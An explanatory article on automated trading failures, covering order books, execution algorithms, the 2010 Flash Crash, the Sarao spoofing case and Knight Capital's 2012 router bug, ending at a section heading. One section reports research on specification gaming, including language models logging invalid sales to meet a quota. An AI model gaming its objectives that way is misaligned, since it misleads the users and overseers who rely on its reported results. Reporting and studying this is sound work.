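# Flash crashes and trading errors by automated financial systems, and what they show about ambiguous objectives

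## How trading algorithms take instructions, and how instructions fail

In automated trading, computer programs decide on, send and manage orders in financial markets. The practice is now routine. Around the start of 2026, Coalition Greenwich, a finance-industry research firm, found that traders at investing institutions ran nearly 40% of their business through algorithms. The *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, concluded that such programs had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse.

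Since 2010, trading programs have set off or deepened several flash crashes, which are very fast, deep falls in price that largely reverse within minutes or hours. Other programs have cost their owners large sums without moving the whole market. Some of these programs followed their instructions exactly, while others ran code that departed from the instructions or used a number that someone had mistyped. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know something about how a market matches orders and what a trading program receives from its user.

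### The order book

For each security, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of waiting buy and sell orders sorted by price. Buy orders are called bids and sell orders are called asks. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the spread, and the point halfway between them is the mid-price. When several orders wait at the same price, most exchanges fill the earliest first, as *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) explains.

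A trader can send two basic kinds of order. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available, while a limit order trades only at a price the trader sets or better. According to the SEC's investor bulletin *Understanding Order Types*, updated in August 2026, a market order doesn't guarantee a price, and a limit order may never trade.

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose the lowest ask for a share is $20.02, five groups of bids are waiting, and someone sends a market order to sell 2,000 shares.

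| Bid price | Shares wanted | Shares sold | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | 300 | 300 | $6,000 |
| $19.99 | 500 | 500 | $9,995 |
| $19.95 | 400 | 400 | $7,980 |
| $19.80 | 600 | 600 | $11,880 |
| $19.00 | 1,000 | 200 | $3,800 |
| Total | 2,800 | 2,000 | $39,655 |

Trades happen at the prices of the orders already waiting, a rule that *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) illustrates with a similar order book for Microsoft shares. The sell order therefore starts at the highest bid and uses up four price levels and part of a fifth. The last trade takes place at $19.00, 5% below the best bid a moment earlier, even though nobody has learned anything new about the company. If buyers then return with bids near $20.00, the price recovers, and the result is a small flash crash.

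With a price limit of $19.95, the same order would have sold only 1,200 shares. The other 800 would have stayed in the order book as the new lowest ask, perhaps for a long time.

Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. This book has plenty of liquidity for a sale of 300 shares but little for a sale of 2,000. Market makers provide much of the liquidity in real markets. The SEC's *Market Maker* page defines a market maker as a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a stock continuously at publicly quoted prices. The firm hopes to buy at the bid, sell at the ask and keep the spread.

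Many of the firms that now supply bids and asks are high-frequency traders. The term had no legal definition when the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* appeared in 2014, but the SEC had listed the usual traits in 2010: very fast programs, computers placed close to the exchange's own, positions held only briefly, many orders cancelled soon after they are placed, and little or nothing held overnight. Supporters credit these firms with narrower spreads. Critics say liquidity is partly an illusion if its owners can withdraw it in a fraction of a second. In the example, if the owners of the three middle groups of bids cancel them, a sale of only 500 shares is enough to take the price to $19.00.

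### What the user of a trading program specifies

The obvious remedy for the 2,000-share problem is to sell slowly. Ten orders of 200 shares, sent a minute apart, would each sell at $20.00 if buyers refilled the best bid between them. An execution algorithm is a program that automates this by splitting a client's large order (the parent order) into small ones (child orders) and deciding when to send them. In *Trading Algorithms*, Beason and Wahal (2020) traced 2.3 million parent orders to 300 million child orders, or about 130 each. Those orders had a notional value (the total market value of the securities in them) of $2.1 trillion, but resulted in only $388 billion of trades.

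The instruction to such a program has four parts: a goal, constraints, a stopping condition and data to read.

The goal is harder to state than it looks. In the BIS's *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a study group at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, described six types of algorithm in the currency markets. Each has its own idea of a good execution:

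- A time-sliced program sells equal amounts at equal intervals. To sell $60 million in an hour, it sells about $1 million a minute.
- A historical-volume program follows the market's usual pattern of busy and quiet periods.
- A percentage-of-volume program aims to be a fixed share of current trading. With a target of 10%, it sells 1,000 shares while everyone else trades 9,000, and 10,000 while everyone else trades 90,000.
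- A pegged program places its orders near the best price and waits for someone to accept them.
- An implementation-shortfall program tries to keep its average price close to the mid-price at the start.
- A sweeping program takes everything available at once, down to the user's price limit.

Implementation shortfall measures the cost of a bad execution. In the example, the mid-price at the start was $20.01, so 2,000 shares were worth $40,020. The market order brought in $39,655, so the shortfall was $365, or about 18 cents a share.

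The study group mainly argues that none of these designs can do everything. Selling quickly pushes the price down, selling slowly exposes the seller to market moves in the meantime, and a sale that waits for good conditions may never finish. The instruction "get the best price" therefore doesn't specify a single course of action. The user has to rank the three dangers, and most of the programs have an urgency setting for this.

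Constraints narrow the program's choices. Beason and Wahal's records of parent orders have fields for start and end times, quantity, and limits on price or volume. The BIS study group also described caps on order size, checks that incoming market data are plausible, and limits on the hours in which a program may run. The usual stopping condition is that the program has sold the full quantity or run out of time. As a backup, there may be a kill switch, which stops all of a firm's or a program's orders at once.

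A trading algorithm's data are mostly quotes from trading venues and its own record of which orders traded and at what price. The data matter as much as the goal, because any rule about "the price" refers to the price in a particular feed. Most currency algorithms use prices from the main trading venues as their reference for the market price, and some may stop working if those prices disappear.

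Traders sometimes leave the price field empty on purpose. Someone who must sell today may accept a poor price rather than risk not selling. But careful users tend to fill the field in. Of the 15 central banks that the BIS study group surveyed, five used execution algorithms. All five had people watching the execution, and most set limits, chiefly on price.

### Fixed rules, learned strategies and language models

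Most execution algorithms follow fixed rules written by people, such as a rule that sets the size of an order based on the last minute's trading volume. Later versions add statistical models of the market, but in 2020 the BIS study group found little use of machine learning. Firms used it mainly to tune settings in advance, and seldom let a program change its own decision rules while trading.

A second kind of program learns from reward, a method called reinforcement learning. Its designers write a formula that scores results, such as profit minus a penalty for risk, and the program finds a strategy by trial and error.

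The newest kind is the language-model agent, a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as trades or transfers, and carries them out through software tools. Its user can give the goal in ordinary sentences. Some of these agents now hold real money.

Most of the famous incidents involved programs that followed fixed rules, which many people would not call AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interprets European Union law similarly, excluding systems that run only on human-written rules for carrying out operations automatically. The boundary is not sharp, because the guidelines count some older expert systems, which reason from knowledge that human specialists encoded, as AI. But a simple order-slicing program clearly falls outside the definition.

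The difference affects where ambiguity can cause harm. A fixed-rule program's instructions are unambiguous because code has to specify a particular number or feed. If the client's request could be read two ways, a programmer or trader chose one reading before the program ran, perhaps without noticing. A program that learns from reward also has an exact formula, but the formula may not match what its designers wanted. Only the language-model agent receives the ambiguous request itself and interprets it while trading.

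### Five kinds of failure

The classification below is meant for comparing incidents, and no regulator uses it. The examples are invented, and most reuse the order book above.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted term | The instruction leaves out something its author cared about | A client asks for the sale of 2,000 shares by noon, gives no lowest price, and gets $19.00 for the last of them |
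| Unclear reference | A word or number can point to more than one thing | A client asks for a sale "if the price falls to $19.90", which could mean the last trade or the best bid |
| Faulty implementation | The goal was clear but the code did something else | The program should stop at 2,000 shares, but a bug resets its count every minute |
| Mistaken input | The goal and the code were sound but someone entered a wrong value | A trader types 20,000 instead of 2,000 |
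| Conflicting interest | The program serves its owner's stated goal at the expense of other traders or the market | A program built to maximise profit posts large buy orders to lift the price, sells, and cancels them before they trade |

Only the omitted term and the unclear reference are cases of ambiguity in the strict sense. In both, the instruction fits more than one course of action, and its author would have distinguished between them. A rough test is whether a competent stranger given the instruction would need to ask a question before starting, such as "At any price?" or "Which price?" The trader who typed 20,000 gave a clear order, as did the owner of the profit-maximising program, who may be happy with the result.

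Ordinary investors can run into unclear reference when they place a stop order, which is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. At that level, the order becomes a market order. The SEC tells investors to ask their broker what triggers a stop order, because some firms use only the last sale price and others use quoted prices. In the order book just after the sale with the $19.95 limit, the last sale was at $19.95 and the best remaining bid is $19.80. A stop order at $19.90 would trigger at a firm that uses the best bid but not at one that uses the last sale.

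The omitted term is the category easiest to misuse, because after any loss someone can say that the instruction should have included "and do not lose money". By that standard, every loss would count as a case of ambiguity. The category should apply only when there is some evidence that whoever wrote the instruction cared about the missing term beforehand and could have stated it. It does not cover a seller who left the price field empty because the sale had to happen that day.

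One incident can also involve several kinds of failure. Suppose the trader who types 20,000 also sets no price limit. The order fills every bid, 2,800 shares in all, and still has 17,200 shares to sell. Either the correct number or a limit of $19.95 would have prevented most of the damage, so it makes little sense to argue over which mistake was the real cause.

### Specification gaming

AI researchers describe a related problem called specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its stated goal without achieving the intended result. Amodei and Clark gave a well-known example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). A program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle the same few blocks instead of finishing the race. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues collected about 60 such cases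 and attributed them to how the task was described, since the learning method had worked as designed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) listed algorithmic trading among the settings where such an outcome could be catastrophic.

Language models also game their objectives. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines gaming as an action that scores highly on some evaluation but that neither the developers nor the users intended. It tested leading models of 2025 in eight settings, and every model gamed at least some of the time in most of them. In the setting closest to finance, a model had to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter and could reach its quota only by logging invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning raised the rate of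 gaming by between 32% and 170% in the four pairs of models compared. An explicit instruction not to exploit particular features of the task cut the rate substantially but did not eliminate gaming, so adding the missing term to the instructions only partly fixes the problem in these systems.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, raised the same concern in its *2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025). The report's list of risks from AI agents includes badly designed reward functions that lead an agent to decisions harmful to investors or markets, and agents that go beyond what the user intended.

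Specification gaming overlaps most with the omitted term, as when the boat's designers left finishing the race out of the score. But gaming usually involves a learning program that searches, trying many strategies and keeping those that score well. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better learner can exploit a small specification error that a weaker one would never find. A fixed-rule program does not search, so if its instruction lacks a price limit, it sells at $19.00 only when the order book happens to be thin that day. A learning program that scores better by emptying the book will tend to find a way to do so.

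## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped about 1,000 points, and a few well-known shares briefly traded for a cent. No economic or company news could explain a fall and recovery of that size. Newspapers and regulators called it the Flash Crash, and similar crashes since then have also been called flash crashes.

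Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, investigated the crash together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that they released preliminary findings on 18 May and full findings on 30 September. Their joint report traced the crash to a nervous market and one very large automated sale by a mutual fund company, which researchers later identified as Waddell & Reed. The company's execution algorithm followed trading volume and had no price limit, so on this account the crash looks like a clear case of a term omitted from an objective. Researchers have since proposed several other causes, and the missing price limit matters more under some of them than others.

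### The afternoon in sequence

The sale took place in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contract's value rises and falls with the index, so a fund can protect itself against a fall in share prices by selling E-minis without selling its shares. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day, and all trading went through a single electronic order book at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes this market in detail.

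Markets had been uneasy since the morning. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, blamed worsening economic news from Europe and said that by mid-afternoon sellers were having trouble finding buyers. The joint report gives this sequence, in Eastern time:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owns |
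| 2:41 | Prices begin to fall steeply |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its level before the drop |

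The company's program fed orders into the market with only one target, which was to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes.

High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis, which had become cheap, and at the same time sold either the underlying shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the same index. These trades moved selling pressure from the futures market in Chicago to the stock exchanges around New York.

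The five-second pause at 2:45:28 was automatic. The exchange's software stops trading when stop orders triggering one another would otherwise move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set the reopening price.

Some individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, testified to the Senate that Procter & Gamble fell about 36% and 3M about 18%. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) repeat an account in which the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

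Prices like these came from placeholder quotes. Market makers had to keep some bid and some ask in the order book at all times, and many met the duty with a bid of a cent and an ask of $100,000, which they never expected anyone to accept. When the real bids disappeared, a market order to sell could reach the placeholder. Many of the sell orders came from ordinary investors whose stop orders had just turned into market orders. These investors had also left out a lowest price, and in percentage terms the omission hurt some of them far more than it hurt the fund company. That evening the exchanges cancelled the trades that were 60% or more away from the earlier price. Someone who had sold at half price got no such relief. (Regulators and exchanges later added pauses for single stocks.)

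### Trading volume as a stand-in for liquidity

In calmer conditions, the same instruction would have produced a slow sale. Kirilenko and colleagues counted an average of 98.67 contracts traded per second over the three previous days, or about 5,900 a minute. At nine percent of that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken about two hours and twenty minutes to sell all 75,000. On 6 May, it sold about 2,700 a minute before the pause and finished the order in about 20 minutes.

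The program sold faster because its rule used trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. But volume also rises when traders resell the same contracts to one another. Suppose that 10,000 contracts trade in a minute, and that long-term buyers, who intend to keep what they buy, will take 900 a minute at the current price. The program sells 900 in the next minute, and these buyers take them all. Then high-frequency traders start reselling contracts to one another, and volume doubles to 20,000. The program now sells 1,800 a minute, but the long-term buyers still want only 900.

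The intermediaries have to hold the other 900 contracts each minute, but they are willing to hold only a small number. Their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied. At 900 contracts a minute, they reach that limit in under seven minutes. The price then has to fall until it attracts new buyers.

The program's own sales can also feed back into its target. Let *m* be the number of times each contract changes hands within a minute, counting the program's own sale, and suppose that 10,000 contracts a minute trade for unrelated reasons. The program's sales then follow a simple rule:

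sales next minute = 0.09 × (10,000 + *m* × sales this minute)

| Times each contract changes hands (*m*) | Program's sales in the tenth minute | Level at which sales settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989 | 989 |
| 5 | 1,636 | 1,636 |
| 8 | 3,094 | 3,214 |
| 10 | 5,862 | 9,000 |
| 12 | 13,038 | none: sales keep growing |

The tipping point is 1 divided by 0.09, or about 11 contracts of trading volume for each contract the program sells. Below it, resale makes the program sell faster, but its selling rate eventually levels off. Above it, each contract sold adds enough volume to make the program sell more than one contract in the following minute, even if no long-term buyer has arrived.

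The real loop was probably milder than the one in the bottom row. High-frequency traders accounted for 29% of the E-mini's volume on 6 May, down from 34% on the days before, so resale among them can explain only part of the surge. The best evidence for the loop comes from the 14 seconds before the pause, when these traders turned over about 130 contracts for every one they kept.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed that the sale was large enough to matter. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume of 5.7 million, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. It also described the sale as a genuine hedge for a $75 billion portfolio. But the sale's small share of volume is weak evidence that its effect was small if the same contracts were traded repeatedly and counted each time.

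Net positions are a better guide. Kirilenko and colleagues found that between 2:32 and the pause, investors who were building up large short positions sold 33,944 more contracts than investors on the opposite side bought. The fund company's program sold about 35,000 in the same period. Without it, long-term buying and selling would roughly have balanced if everyone else had behaved the same, but they might not have, since some of them were reacting to the falling price.

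### The missing price term

Economists and trading firms have a standard way to write down what a large seller wants. Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss set it out in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (2000). The seller picks the schedule of sales that minimises

E[*C*] + λ Var[*C*]

Here *C* is the implementation shortfall of the whole sale, E[*C*] is its expected value and Var[*C*] is its variance, a measure of how unpredictable the cost is. Suppose the seller has *X* contracts and divides the available time into intervals of length τ, selling *n*ₖ contracts in interval *k* and holding *x*ₖ afterwards. Leaving out the spread and a small correction, the two parts are

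E[*C*] = ½γ*X*² + (η/τ) Σ *n*ₖ²

Var[*C*] = σ²τ Σ *x*ₖ²

The symbols stand for the following:

- γ is permanent impact, or how far each contract sold lowers the price for good. The total is the same however the seller spreads the sale out.
- η is temporary impact, or how far the price dips while someone is selling at a given speed. Because the model squares each *n*ₖ, selling 500 contracts in each of two intervals costs half as much as selling 1,000 in one.
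- σ is volatility, the size of the price's random movements. It counts against a slow sale because the unsold contracts remain exposed to those movements.
- λ is the seller's aversion to risk, or how much extra expected cost the seller accepts to reduce the variance by one unit.

A steady sale shows the trade-off most simply. If the seller takes a total time *T*, the temporary impact costs about η*X*²/*T* and the variance is about σ²*X*²*T*/3. Adding the first to λ times the second and minimising over *T* gives

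*T* = √(3η/λ) / σ

So the sale should take longer when selling moves the price more, and less time when the market is more volatile. If bids thin out enough to multiply η by 16 and volatility doubles, the right duration doubles. Under the 9% rule, the duration is *X* divided by 9% of the volume per minute, a formula that doesn't include price impact, volatility or the seller's attitude to risk.

The rule makes sense on most days. A busy market can usually absorb more, and if η is inversely proportional to volume, selling a fixed share of volume keeps the temporary loss on each contract constant. The designers of such a program have in effect assumed that volume measures liquidity. On 6 May volume soared, so a fixed share meant faster selling, even as the bids in the order book fell below 1% of their morning level. If η had risen in inverse proportion to those bids, it would have grown roughly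 a hundredfold, and a seller following Almgren and Chriss would have taken about ten times as long unless volatility had also risen tenfold.

The company's history suggests that it omitted price from its instruction unintentionally. According to the joint report, it had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using manual trading and several algorithms that took price, time and volume into account. In that sale, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. The company therefore knew how to include price in an instruction and had once considered it worth doing.

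The instruction also had no deadline, which doesn't fit well with the possible explanation that the company feared a further fall on 6 May and accepted any price in order to sell quickly. A seller in a hurry would have specified a time. If volume had stayed at the level of the previous days, the sale would have run past the 4 p.m. close of the stock market.

A better objective might not have been enough to prevent the crash. People have set off similar falls without any such program. Kyle and Obizhaeva compare the 2010 sale with other large sales that coincided with crashes, including one in January 2008, when the French bank Société Générale sold positions worth billions of euros that a rogue trader had built up. Sellers who do take price into account also have to estimate how their own trades will affect it. In *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017), each simulated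 trader solves its own execution problem but may be wrong about how its trades affect prices and how prices would move without them, and small flash crashes can still occur.

A price limit requires no such estimate. With a limit 2% below the price at 2:32, the program would have stopped selling well before the exchange's pause. This would have left the seller with an unfinished hedge in a falling market, and nobody at 2:44 could have known that the fall was about to reverse.

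### The part played by high-frequency traders

The joint report drew partly on an early version of the work by Kirilenko and colleagues. They had CFTC records of every regular E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with account numbers for buyer and seller. More than 15,000 accounts traded. E-mini traders have no official labels such as "market maker", so the researchers sorted the accounts by behaviour.

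They first looked for intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold all day but never held a large position. To qualify, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash, end those days with an average position of no more than 5% of its volume, and stay close to that position from minute to minute. They called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, Market Makers. An account kept its label on 6 May whatever it did that day. Other accounts that ended a day with a position of at least 15% of their volume were Fundamental Buyers or Sellers. The remaining accounts that traded at least 10 contracts were Opportunistic Traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs.

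The researchers' main test was whether the intermediaries responded differently to falling prices during the crash. For each second, they related the change in each group's holdings to the price change in that second and in the previous 20, and checked whether this relationship changed during the period from 2:32 until the pause. It changed for the Market Makers, but for the High Frequency Traders it differed for only one of the lagged price changes, and a joint test found no significant difference.

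Both groups bought as prices fell, but the High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts and the Market Makers never more than 1,500. Shortly before the pause, the High Frequency Traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell significantly further as they sold. Opportunistic Traders bought most of the surplus, probably because they could offset their purchases by selling shares.

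The researchers judged high-frequency traders less harshly in later versions of their paper. In the May 2011 version, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made it worse. In the May 2014 version, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues wrote that the traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the final version, which the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2016, they wrote only that the traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

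These conclusions are compatible, because a trading habit that does little harm in a deep market can do a lot in a thin one. The final version describes such a habit. On ordinary days, High Frequency Traders made 34% of the sales that hit waiting bids, but 55% of them in the last 100 contracts before the best bid fell. They were quick to take the last bids at the old price, and they behaved much the same way on 6 May. The data cover only completed trades, so they can't show how many bids the traders cancelled or declined to post.

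The fund company's program still contributed to the crash. It was selling 75,000 contracts without regard to price, some of them to intermediaries who had room for only 6,000. But ignoring price was dangerous only because the intermediaries would hold so few contracts. If they had been willing to hold 50,000 for half an hour, the same instruction might have gone unnoticed.

### Toxic order flow and broken links between markets

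Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued in 2011 that order flow had already become toxic before 2:32, meaning that market makers were losing money to traders who knew more than they did. Market makers in that position tend to quote less or leave the market.

Their measure, the Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading (VPIN), divides trading into buckets of equal volume. If buyers start 2,000 of the 10,000 trades in a bucket and sellers start 8,000, the imbalance is 6,000, or 60%. VPIN is the average imbalance over several recent buckets. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises their result as showing that toxicity was increasing before the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues describe abnormal levels in the hours before it.

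VPIN would explain why the order book was so thin when the big sale began, but a thin order book doesn't by itself make prices fall 5%. On this account, the lack of a price condition in the selling program still matters, perhaps more, because a program that monitored its own effect on the price would have had a warning that the volume figure didn't provide. The account does weaken the idea that this omission alone was enough to cause the crash.

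Normally, when the E-mini becomes cheap relative to SPY, arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell SPY until the prices line up, so a seller in Chicago also benefits from buyers in New York. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, offer what they call suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down and left the seller dependent on local buyers. By their timing, as Aldrich and colleagues report it, the breakdown began at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, and ended at about 2:53:33.

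Their study used the seller's own trade records. *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen's INSEAD Knowledge summary, reports an estimated extra cost of $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or roughly 2.4% to 5.6% of the sale's value. Most of the contracts traded in the minutes after the link broke. At the widest gap, buyers were offering over 1% more for SPY than sellers were asking for the equivalent E-mini contract.

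The breakdown came about 12 minutes after the program started and, according to the two researchers, just before the worst of the fall. It therefore can't explain the first part of the decline, but it could explain why an ordinary fall became a crash. The breakdown also suggests that the missing price limit cost the company more than it first appeared. An instruction to stop selling when the E-mini traded well below SPY would have protected the company from most of the bad trades, and both prices were public.

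Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the seller's program never sold directly to waiting bids and only posted asks for buyers to accept, and that it made most of its sales after the low. The second claim agrees with the joint report, since about 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45. On the first claim, Menkveld and Yueshen found in the seller's records that half of the sell orders were market orders and half were limit orders. A limit on a child order doesn't set a minimum price for the parent order, because the program can send the next child order at a lower price.

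### Order messages and late price reports

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined the E-mini's order book as well as completed trades, using the exchange's messages to reconstruct ten price levels on each side, millisecond by millisecond. They broadly agree with the joint report that an unsettled market, together with the size and method of the fund company's sale, is enough to explain the crash.

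Their argument rests partly on a simulation in which two high-frequency traders share a market with a third agent that represents everyone else and places orders more or less at random. If the price falls by two steps or more over two periods, a high-frequency trader sells to every bid at the best price and posts a new bid one step lower. The researchers ran the model 100 times for each setting and counted a fall or rise of 5% within about a minute as a crash. In a second version, they tilted everyone else's orders towards selling by 9% to represent the fund company.

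| Chance that the next move belongs to everyone else | Runs with a crash, balanced orders | Runs with a crash, extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |

Extra selling makes crashes more likely in every row, but the withdrawal of other traders has a larger effect. The model's high-frequency traders follow a rule that the researchers chose because it can produce a crash, so the table isn't proof that real traders behaved this way. Other models can reproduce the event with a large sale alone. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which mainly tests language-model traders, a sell program based on the one in 2010 lowers the price by 9.2% by itself.

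Aldrich and colleagues also found a fault in the market's data. Trades outside the exchanges made up 18% of SPY volume that day, and firms had 90 seconds to report them. From about 2:42:45 the public feed mixed current prices with increasingly old ones, and for three and a half minutes it did not mark the old ones as late. On 6 May, SPY's reported prices differed by more than 50 cents within 878 quarter-second intervals, all after the delays began. There was no more than one such interval on any of the other 33 days in the study's sample.

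A trading program that read this feed would have seen the price jump back and forth, and its owner might have set it to stop quoting in such conditions. The timing fits this explanation, since prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after the E-mini reopened and began to rise only when the late reports also halted. This casts some doubt on the usual view that the five-second pause ended the crash. However, the frantic trading could have caused the delays, and the researchers call the idea preliminary.

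If this account is right, the data that other traders' programs received was partly to blame. The fund company's instruction would still explain the heavy selling and most of the company's own loss, but not why the buyers left.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015 the US Department of Justice and the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, of helping to cause the crash by spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders without intending to trade, to make other traders overestimate buying or selling interest. According to the criminal complaint, Sarao's program typically placed orders to sell 600 contracts at each of four price levels, the fourth to the seventh from the best ask. These 2,400 contracts seemed to be for sale but were priced too far from the market to trade.

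Aldrich and colleagues found the pattern in the order book, where asks heavily outnumbered bids in the hour before the crash, but only at the four deeper levels. They then used data from 34 days, including 6 May, to test whether such imbalances predict price changes over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts at those four levels was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percent. The E-mini fell about 500 basis points before the pause, some 37,000 times as much. When 6 May was excluded from the sample, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

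The test measures an average effect, mostly on normal days. Aldrich and colleagues accept that some trading programs might have left the market because they detected imbalances deep in the order book, which nobody can now rule out. But they consider it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash, and argue that he couldn't have foreseen it in any case.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. In January 2020 a federal judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. His guilty plea does not establish how much his spoofing contributed to the crash of 6 May.

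If Sarao's program did contribute, the crash also involved conflicting interests, because his program served him at other traders' expense and helped to thin out the market. The fund company's program counted only completed trades when setting its pace, so Sarao's fake orders, which were meant never to trade, could affect that pace only through other people's reactions. But the fake orders might have driven away the buyers that the fund company's program needed, and because that program ignored price, it would have kept selling after they had gone.

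## Software errors at Knight Capital, Everbright and Goldman Sachs, 2012 to 2013

The program that sold 75,000 futures contracts in 2010 followed its instructions, but in 2012 and 2013 three securities firms lost control of programs that placed orders nobody had asked for. Knight Capital in New Jersey built up several billion dollars of unwanted positions. Everbright Securities in Shanghai ordered 23.4 billion yuan of shares in two seconds, and Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 options orders to exchanges at the wrong price.

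People at all three firms knew what they wanted the software to do. The errors came from old code, a wrong function call and a bad configuration. Knight's case could still be called ambiguous, because its software contained a symbol with two meanings.

### How Knight's router lost count

Knight's own trades and its customers' made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Its order router, SMARS, received parent orders from other parts of the firm's system and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), gives the fullest account of what went wrong in the router.

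The trouble started with Power Peg, a routine that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers, where other code could still call it. When in use, Power Peg counted the shares its child orders had bought or sold and stopped when the count reached the size of the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use the count. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change, so it didn't notice that the routine could no longer detect when an order was complete.

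In outline, the loop changed like this:

```
Before the change
    filled = 0
    while filled < parent_size:
        send a child order
        filled = filled + shares just traded

After the change
    filled = 0
    while filled < parent_size:
        send a child order
```

Suppose a customer wants 300 shares and each child order buys 100. The first version sends three child orders and stops. The second never stops, because nothing inside the loop changes the count from zero. The SEC describes the code without printing it, so the real version may have differed in detail, but the effect was the same. Power Peg would now keep sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

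The fault did no harm for seven years because no order called the routine. Knight then wrote code to take part in the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, a new scheme for orders from individual investors that was due to open on 1 August 2012. To mark the orders that should use the new code, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no field) that had once switched on Power Peg. It meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, which would have left the flag with only its new meaning.

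From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. As a result, "yes" now meant the exchange's new program on seven servers but still meant Power Peg on the eighth.

On the morning of 1 August, brokers sent Knight orders from customers eligible for the new program. The seven updated servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and kept sending child orders for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

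In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. It was short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it would have to buy back. Knight had neither borrowed nor arranged to borrow many of these shares, which broke a separate set of SEC rules.

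Knight's own orders moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of all volume and the price moved by over 10%. A firm that pushes a price up by 10% while buying can expect to sell for less once its buying stops. Knight lost more than $460 million, about 7% of the combined positions, or $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

### Why nobody stopped the orders for 45 minutes

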